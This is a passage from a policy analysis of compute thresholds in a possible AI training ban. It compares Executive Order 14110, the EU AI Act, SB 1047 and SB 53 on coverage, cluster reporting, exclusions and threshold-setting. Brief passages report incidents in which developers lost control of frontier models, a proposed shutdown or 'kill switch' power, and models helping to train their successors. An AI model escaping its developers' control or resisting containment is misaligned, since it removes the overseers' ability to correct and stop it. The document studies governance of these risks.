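It uses the same cluster, so training should take 26 days. On day 24 the model is still improving quickly, and the company decides to continue to 36 trillion tokens, or 1.08 × 10^26 operations. The total passes 10^26 on day 29 and training ends on day 31. Assuming the model also meets the other conditions, such as SB 1047's cost test, coverage would begin as follows:

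| Rule | When coverage begins |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Day 24, or day 29 on the strict reading of "was trained" |
| EU AI Act | Notice due within two weeks of the first estimate, because 9 × 10^25 is already above 10^25 |
| The EU notice rule with a threshold of 10^26 | Day 24, with notice due by day 38 |
| SB 1047 | Before day 1, when the company did not expect to be covered |
| SB 53 | Day 24 for the developer, day 29 for the model |

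The hypothetical European rule at 10^26 would work badly here, because the company could lawfully send its notice a week after training ended. In practice, a cautious provider would notify at the start. With the Commission's 30 per cent margin, a training run planned at 9 × 10^25 could easily exceed the limit.

SB 1047 had the opposite problem because its duties applied before training, and by day 24 the company could no longer fulfil them on time. The bill had no clause for a run that became larger than planned. A court might have found a violation, or it might have required the safeguards only before the company continued past the threshold. The second reading is fairer, but it would have encouraged developers to plan a modest run and extend it later.

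A ban can deal with this case without proof of what the developer originally intended, by forbidding training past the limit and requiring approval before anyone raises the number of tokens in the configuration. The company in the example would have to stop at about 33.3 trillion tokens. It would lose little of the work, because it could save a checkpoint and resume later if the regulator agreed. But a cluster of this size contains about 100,000 H100s, and leaving them idle would cost roughly $5 million a day at $2 per chip per hour, so companies would press the regulator for a quick answer.

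The amount of compute a developer intends to use would still matter for runs that have barely begun. If a developer has performed 10^24 operations of a planned 10^27, an inspector should be able to stop the run before it crosses the threshold.

### Reporting the machines

Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 also regulated the computers. In the executive order, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Under the interim conditions on govinfo, a cluster counted if it met three criteria:

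1. Its machines were in a single data centre.
2. Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines.
3. It had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The networking condition distinguishes a training cluster from a building of unrelated servers. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange the parameter changes they compute. For a model with 500 billion parameters, one full set of changes is about a terabyte at two bytes each, which would take 80 seconds to send over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link. Large clusters spread this traffic over many links. With much slower networks, most chips would spend their time waiting for data.

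Whether a cluster meets the peak-speed condition depends on the number format. About 101,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, but half as many reach it with 8-bit numbers. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which is just under the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and almost twice the threshold in 8-bit.

The single-data-centre condition quickly became dated. Less than two months after Biden signed the order, Google disclosed that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. SB 1047 dropped the condition, so two buildings with a fast enough connection could have counted as one cluster. That definition could still miss a training run spread over slow connections. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and exchange results about 500 times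 less often than in standard training. They tested it on small models, but a ban would give developers a strong reason to improve it.

SB 1047 required operators of computing clusters to check customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, but it did not require them to register their clusters with the state. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, the checks covered the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and whether the customer intended to train such a model. Operators also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. The shutdown duty would be valuable in a ban because a regulator could stop a training run without the developer's cooperation. A ban would need a much larger penalty than SB 1047's maximum of $50,000 for a first violation, which is about fifteen minutes' rent for 100,000 H100s.

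Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a comparable clause. This omission is significant because facilities are easier to find than training runs. A cluster that only just met the American definition would need about 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations, and building it takes far longer. A report during construction could give outsiders a year's warning. Once the cluster exists, however, its owner can quickly switch it from serving customers to training. A cluster ten times as fast would finish the same run in under three days. Inspectors can therefore use facility reports to decide where to look, but somebody still has to monitor what the machines are doing.

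Clusters slower than the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second can also reach 10^26 operations. About 32,500 H100s can do so in three months, though their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is only a third of that threshold. The order's clause on foreign customers had the same gap. Its interim test covered a model only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A foreign company could have rented 32,500 H100s for three months without meeting that test.

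A ban could choose its reporting threshold from the warning time that inspectors want:

peak speed = training limit ÷ (utilisation × time)

At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster would need a capacity of about 8 × 10^18 operations per second, or 8,000 H100s, to reach a limit of 10^26 operations in a year. Any smaller cluster would need more than a year to complete a forbidden run on its own. If the limit were 10^24, about 80 chips would be enough.

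### Who falls outside?

The instruments leave out some developers and models even when the compute is above the threshold.

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government developers | Model reports came only from "companies" | Covered, but with a national-security exclusion | Not covered | No express rule; "person" is undefined |
| Models used only internally | Covered | Disputed | Covered | Covered, mostly for large developers |
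| Narrow models | Unclear | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Foreign developers | Mainly through reports by American cloud companies | Covered if the model reaches the EU market | No express rule | No express rule |

A disclosure law can leave out narrow models, such as chess programs, with little harm because few people need published safety frameworks for them. The definitions of a general model differ, with SB 53 covering one "designed for generality of output" and the AI Act covering one that "displays significant generality". SB 53's wording is more predictable, because a developer knows what it is designing before training starts but may learn what the model displays only afterwards. It is also easier to abuse, because a developer could describe a general model as a specialised one.

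The European Commission gives examples of models that would be outside its rules even at 10^24 FLOP, including ones that only transcribe speech or play video games. It treats code as text, so a large model that writes code would normally count as general-purpose unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks well. This matters for a ban because a model built only to do AI research might be what the ban's supporters fear. SB 1047 had no generality test, and a ban with separate licences for narrow models wouldn't need one either.

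Leaving out governments is more serious. A state may have little reason to make its own laboratories publish safety frameworks, and it can supervise them in other ways. But under a ban, the same exclusion would let the government continue the race it had forbidden companies to run. SB 1047 also exempted products and services where its requirements would strictly conflict with a federal contract, but it still covered other uses of the same model. SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, but a company that works for the government is still a frontier developer.

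Public authorities can be providers under the AI Act. The Act's military exclusion, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, covers AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A model that a company sells to both an army and the public would not be excluded. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models, though the Act separately leaves national security to the member states. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional-law blog, notes that national security is difficult to distinguish from public security. Such distinctions hardly matter for a ban, because a model trained exclusively for an army can be as dangerous as one for sale. The 1974 nuclear treaty limited the two governments' own weapons tests, and exempting their armed forces would have made it worthless.

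The AI Act's research exclusions would also defeat a training ban. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one covers models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. Another covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. These exclusions make sense in product law because the public doesn't yet have the product. But all training of a new model happens before its release, so a ban with the second exclusion wouldn't apply to that training.

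That exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission during training. The Commission's answers to common questions suggest a solution by referring to notice about models "to be placed on the EU market". On that reading, a developer would have to notify early if it plans to sell its model in the EU, but probably not if it plans to keep the model to itself. In the second case, the Commission would have to rely on the developer's account of its plans.

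### Models that never leave the company

Companies often use a new model before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it to the public. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that it is an open question whether the AI Act covers such use. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is most concerned about models that help design and train their successors.

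The argument for coverage starts with a recital under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. A model needs tools and access to other software to do much research, so companies nearly always build it into a system first. Pistillo adds that the Act may also apply when staff in Europe use an internal system or receive its output from abroad.

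The main counterargument is that the Act applies to general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market and never mentions putting a model into service. Pistillo finds this unpersuasive because it could exclude the most capable models while covering weaker internal systems. That is a good argument about the law's purpose, but the same recital excludes "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines follow this distinction. A company could say that its research model is not essential to anything it currently sells, and the Commission could reply that the model is helping to build the next product.

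A company might also rely on the exclusion for scientific research. Pistillo illustrates the limits of this exclusion with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as laboratory work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. REACH puts research to develop a product in a separate category. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific research, while using a model to improve the company's training methods would be product development. Pistillo concedes that scale is an imperfect guide, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

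SB 53 is clearer about internal use, because it expressly requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries concerning it, normally every three months. But it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer that never released its model would have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but would have few other duties.

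An exclusion for internal use weakens a disclosure law, though employees and later releases may still reveal what happened. The same exclusion would defeat the purpose of a ban, because a company could train the most capable model in the world, use it for research and train a successor, all without offering a product. A ban therefore has to apply to training itself, regardless of what the developer plans to do with the model.

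### Training somewhere else

The AI Act applies to a foreign company that places a general-purpose model on the European market. If the company clearly excludes the EU but another company puts the model into a system there, the European Commission treats that second company as the provider. These rules protect European users fairly well, but whether they apply depends on where the model is sold. A company could train a model of any size in France, sell it only in the United States, and probably not have to notify the Commission. A training ban would have to cover training in Europe and training that European companies direct abroad.

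California would find it harder to restrict training in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let the state ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cruel confinement, even from farms in other states. By analogy, California could perhaps ban the sale of a model trained above a limit. It would have a weaker case for forbidding a Texas company to train one in Texas, and a sales ban wouldn't stop that company from using its own model.

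A federal ban would apply in every state, but training could continue abroad. American companies could build data centres in other countries unless the law also applied to their foreign subsidiaries, and foreign companies could keep training on chips they already owned. Supporters of a national pause might accept this if the country's own developers were far ahead. If there were capable competitors abroad, supporters would need an international agreement like the one the MIRI researchers drafted, or control over the supply of chips.

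## Who can change the threshold, and how quickly?

Better algorithms let developers build more capable models below any fixed threshold, so someone has to be able to change the threshold. The four instruments gave that power to very different bodies.

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the compute threshold | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | State agency, with a board's approval | Legislature, on a department's advice |
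| How often | Regularly, as needed | When the state of the art requires it | Every year from 2027 | Advice every year from 2027 |
| If nobody acts | Interim figures stay | 10^25 stays | Original figures stay | 10^26 stays |
| Result by December 2026 | One proposed rule, never final | No change | Vetoed | No change |

### Executive Order 14110's interim figures

Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with other departments and the director of national intelligence, and to update them regularly. The thresholds of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for biological ones applied only until the secretary defined those conditions.

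The Commerce Department published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, and took comments for a month. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models but would have raised the networking speed that made a cluster reportable from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre and the separate threshold for biological models. President Trump revoked the order four months later, before the department had issued a final rule, so the interim figures applied for the nearly fifteen months the order was in force.

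Drafters of a ban should therefore choose a default number that they could accept for years. A president can change an executive order quickly because Congress doesn't have to vote on it, but the next president can revoke it just as easily. Trump revoked EO 14110 on his first day in office, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's decisions. A pause based on an executive order might not last beyond the term of the president who signed it.

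### Delegated acts in the EU

Article 51(3) of the AI Act tells the Commission to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the Commission adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
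2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.
3. Either body can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both say that they will not object.

A change normally takes about four months after the Commission publishes a draft, or about seven if Parliament or the Council wants more time. The Commission also needs time to prepare the draft. Its power to change the threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it earlier.

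The Commission has not changed the threshold, and the Act doesn't make clear whether it should be raised or lowered. The Center for Data Innovation notes that Article 51(3) mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since a model of a given ability now needs less compute. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and if those models use far more compute than before, that is a reason to raise it.

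### SB 1047's agency and board

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds for new models and for fine-tuning by January 2027 and every year after. According to AGORA's copy, the agency would have had to make the definition of a covered model apply to models that posed a "significant risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. It would also have had to consider similar federal thresholds, the views of interested groups, and the compute used to train covered models already identified as dangerous. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

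That last consideration could support raising the threshold but not lowering it, because covered models were by definition above it. An agency that wanted to cover smaller models would have needed other evidence, which the bill allowed but did not require.

The cost test, which only the legislature could change, would have limited the agency much more. At $2 per hour for an H100, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the compute threshold below that would have had no effect on new models. The agency could therefore have lowered the effective threshold by at most 28 per cent, though it could have raised it as far as its mandate allowed.

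The agency's regulations would also have needed the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state senate: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Leaders of the legislature would have chosen the other four. The bill barred members from taking instructions from anyone or having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But they would have served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, so a governor who disliked a decision could have dismissed a majority of the board.

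### SB 53's yearly recommendations

SB 53 originally let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists removing this power among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology now recommends changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them.

The California Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027 and every year after that on whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources. All three should reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The department must take five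 things into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations. If a federal law or regulation contains a definition, the recommendation must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community, government bodies and others.
3. How well a person can tell, before training or deploying a model, whether the law will cover them. Earlier answers are better.
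4. How complicated it is to work out whether a person or model is covered. Simpler answers are better.
5. Whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three factors favour a compute threshold over a capability test, but they don't indicate what the number should be. The instruction to cover the frontier could support either a higher or a lower number. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the yearly review as a response to "scope creep", the risk that cheaper computing will bring more and more developers above 10^26. That risk is a reason to raise the threshold. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, including some at the frontier, which suggests lowering it.

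The department accepted public input only until the end of May 2026, so nobody could use its form to comment on the Hugging Face intrusion in July or the figures Anthropic disclosed in December. The department can still take both into account. California's register of agency reports has an entry titled *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which lists due dates up to 2039 and showed no filed report in August 2026.

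Even if the department recommends a new threshold on time, the change will probably be slow. Moses writes that California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, and that a faster start needs an urgency clause with a two-thirds vote or some other special route. A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, nineteen months after public input closed. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls almost sixfold over those nineteen months.

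Other Californian proposals would give officials more power to change the limits. The ballot measure on the California Attorney General's website uses 10^26 "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". In December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would limit how much of their computing power the five fastest-moving AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, about four times as often as the legislature normally changes a law. The caps would also be much closer to a prohibition than anything in SB 53.

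### California's November 2026 report

In September 2026, Newsom commissioned a report through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The Government Operations Agency prepared it with outside experts, and the state published it in November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It is separate from the Department of Technology's recommendations, which come from the review SB 53 requires.

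The order asked for advice on at least four possible changes to state law:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having such verifiers check the companies' safety frameworks and reports
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases in which developers lose control of a model, such as the recent incidents at large frontier developers

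The compute threshold is not on this list, and the Governor of California's summary of the report doesn't mention it. The summary does propose baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the threshold less important for companies below 10^26. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state's proposed shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Officials could use such a power without a compute threshold.

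But the threshold could also become more important. Three of the order's four ideas refer to frontier models or large frontier developers, and both terms depend on 10^26. If the legislature adopts them without changing the definition, the threshold that now determines which developers must publish a report will also determine which ones have inspectors working on site. Legislation may come soon, since Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

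### A capability definition from the federal government

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to take the job of setting the threshold away from the states. Under its proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, would consult companies to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and would update it regularly. The think tank worries that legal definitions will otherwise diverge, and that laws based on compute will burden harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

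A federal definition could spread quickly to California, because SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with one where it can. The NSA's classified threshold for cyber capabilities probably wouldn't count as such a definition, since the government hasn't published it in a law or regulation.

The proposal makes sense for disclosure laws, which mostly apply to models that developers can test. As the wording of a training ban, it would fail the first of the five tests, like other capability definitions. CAISI could still use capability tests to choose a compute limit. Suppose the smallest model that shows a dangerous ability took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. If methods improve threefold in the coming year, a developer could match it at the end of that year with

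4 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The year's limit would have to be below that, with some margin for surprises. Officials would have the hard task of assessing capabilities, while developers would only have to stay under the limit. But the method works only if at least one dangerous model already exists, and it gives no guidance about abilities that no model has shown.

### Can an agency redefine a crime?

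If breaking a ban is a crime, an agency that lowers the limit makes new conduct criminal without a vote in the legislature. The US Supreme Court considered a similar power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The defendants had made a stimulant after the Drug Enforcement Administration placed it under temporary control, and they argued that only Congress may decide what is a crime.

The Court unanimously upheld the Toubys' convictions. Congress may delegate such decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Toubys argued that criminal law requires more specific guidance, but the Court left that question open because the drug statute was specific enough either way. The statute required officials to find an imminent hazard to public safety, give 30 days' notice, and consider the pattern and extent of abuse and the risk to public health. It barred people from challenging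 a temporary order directly in court, but the Court said that a defendant could still contest the order's validity at trial.

A statute on training compute could meet this standard fairly easily. It might let a regulator lower the limit when necessary to prevent mass casualties, list the evidence the regulator must consider, and confine the limit to a range such as 10^24 to 10^26 operations. An instruction to "reflect technological developments", a phrase in both SB 1047 and SB 53, would be riskier on its own because it doesn't indicate whether the limit should go up or down. In 2025 the Court upheld another broad delegation, over telephone subsidies, by six votes to three. Some justices clearly want stricter limits on delegation, so drafters have good reason to be specific.

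The EU's treaties are stricter on paper, since they let a delegated act change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at sea borders because they involved political choices, and powers over individuals, that belonged to the legislature. That case concerned a different procedure but the same principle. Lowering a ban's threshold from 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 operations would probably count as a technical update, but lowering it to 10^23, which would forbid projects at many universities, might not.

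### Speed and predictability

If officials can change a threshold overnight, they can keep it current as technology changes, but developers can't rely on it when they plan a training run. Advance notice is a compromise, but under a ban it also gives developers time to carry out runs that the new limit will forbid.

A cluster that just met Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold, running at 40 per cent utilisation, could perform about 10^26 operations in the 30 days' notice that American drug law requires, and about 3 × 10^26 in the EU's three-month objection period. If a regulator announced that the limit would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in three months, the cluster's owner could train three models of almost 10^26 operations, one after another, before the change took effect. This is less of a problem for a reporting law, because a developer who rushed a run through would avoid only some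 reporting.

The legislature could instead write a schedule into the statute. A limit that started at 10^26 and fell by two-thirds every January would be 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Everyone would know the figures years ahead, but the legislature would have to guess how fast efficiency will improve. If efficiency only doubled each year, the limit after three years would be more than three times too strict. If it rose fivefold each year, the limit would be almost five times too lenient. A regulator would still have to correct the schedule occasionally, but the corrections could be smaller and less frequent.

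A regulator who lowers the limit must also be able to find smaller clusters. Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department change the conditions for both models and clusters. SB 1047 fixed its definition of a cluster at 10^20 operations per second, and the agency could not have changed it.

### Runs already under way

Suppose a company has completed 8 × 10^25 operations of a planned 9 × 10^25 when the regulator lowers the limit from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25. At $2 per H100-hour, it has spent about $110 million. None of the four instruments has a special rule for this situation. That matters little as long as exceeding the limit only triggers a report or an evaluation.

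The regulator could order the company to stop at once. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time, but continuing to train after the change is a new act. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), when it let Georgia seize liquor that a man had bought legally before the state banned possessing it. An immediate stop would prevent the last-minute rush, but it would leave the company with an unfinished model already well above the new limit. The order would have to cover what the company may do with the model's weights.

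The alternative is to let existing runs finish. This is fairer, and companies would probably challenge it less, but a developer who expected a cut in the limit would start as many runs as possible beforehand. If the ban required approval for each run, the approval could fix the limit for that run and expire unless training began within, say, 30 days. The regulator could still stop an approved run through an individual order if evidence showed that it was dangerous. Without approvals, quarterly changes like those in the Bonta and Becker bill would be awkward, because a three-month run could easily begin under one limit and end under another.

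### Pressure to raise the limit

Companies would have strong reasons to ask for a higher limit, since idle chips can cost them millions of dollars a day. The groups that benefit from a low limit are larger and less organised. American export controls on computers show how a threshold can rise under this kind of pressure. In 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to countries such as Russia and China. By 2002, Presidents Clinton and Bush had raised the threshold in several steps to 190,000 million. Congress had required 180 days' notice of each increase. Manufacturers complained that their products outgrew the threshold in less time than that, and in 2000 Congress cut the notice period to 60 days.

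Many of those increases were reasonable, because computers above the old threshold had become ordinary products that buyers could get elsewhere. Developers would make the same argument about a training ban once many companies could afford runs above the limit. But a dangerous model becomes more likely as such runs become cheap and common, which is a reason to enforce the ban's limit better rather than raise it.

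One safeguard is to let officials lower the limit but never raise it. Under American energy law, the Energy Department may tighten efficiency standards for household appliances but may not weaken them. In its last days, the Clinton administration issued a stricter standard for air conditioners, which the Federal Register published on 22 January 2001, two days after Clinton left office. The Bush administration tried to replace it with a weaker one before it took effect. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court held that publication had already barred the department from weakening the standard.

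The drawback is that officials who can't undo a mistake may be afraid to act. Suppose that a justified cut in the limit prevents harm worth 30 times what an unjustified cut costs per month. An official should make the cut if

p × 30 > (1 − p) × months until somebody corrects a mistake

where p is the probability that the cut is justified. If the regulator can reverse a mistake after three months, the cut is worthwhile when p is above 9 per cent. If only the legislature can reverse it, and takes eighteen months, p has to be above 38 per cent. A power that only goes down could therefore lead to a higher limit than a power that goes both ways, at least with cautious officials.

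A regulator that can both raise and lower the limit might raise it under pressure and only later learn that this was a mistake. Lowering the limit again doesn't remove the models that developers trained in the meantime, whereas a company that had to wait can still train its model later. This is a good reason to use different procedures for raising and lowering the limit. A regulator could lower it immediately for a fixed period, as with temporary drug controls, and the old limit would return unless the legislature or a slower proceeding confirmed the cut. Raising the limit above the number in the statute would require a vote of the legislature. Officials could then act on weak evidence without making the lower limit permanent, and companies that wanted a higher limit would have to persuade the legislature instead of a few appointees whom a governor can dismiss.
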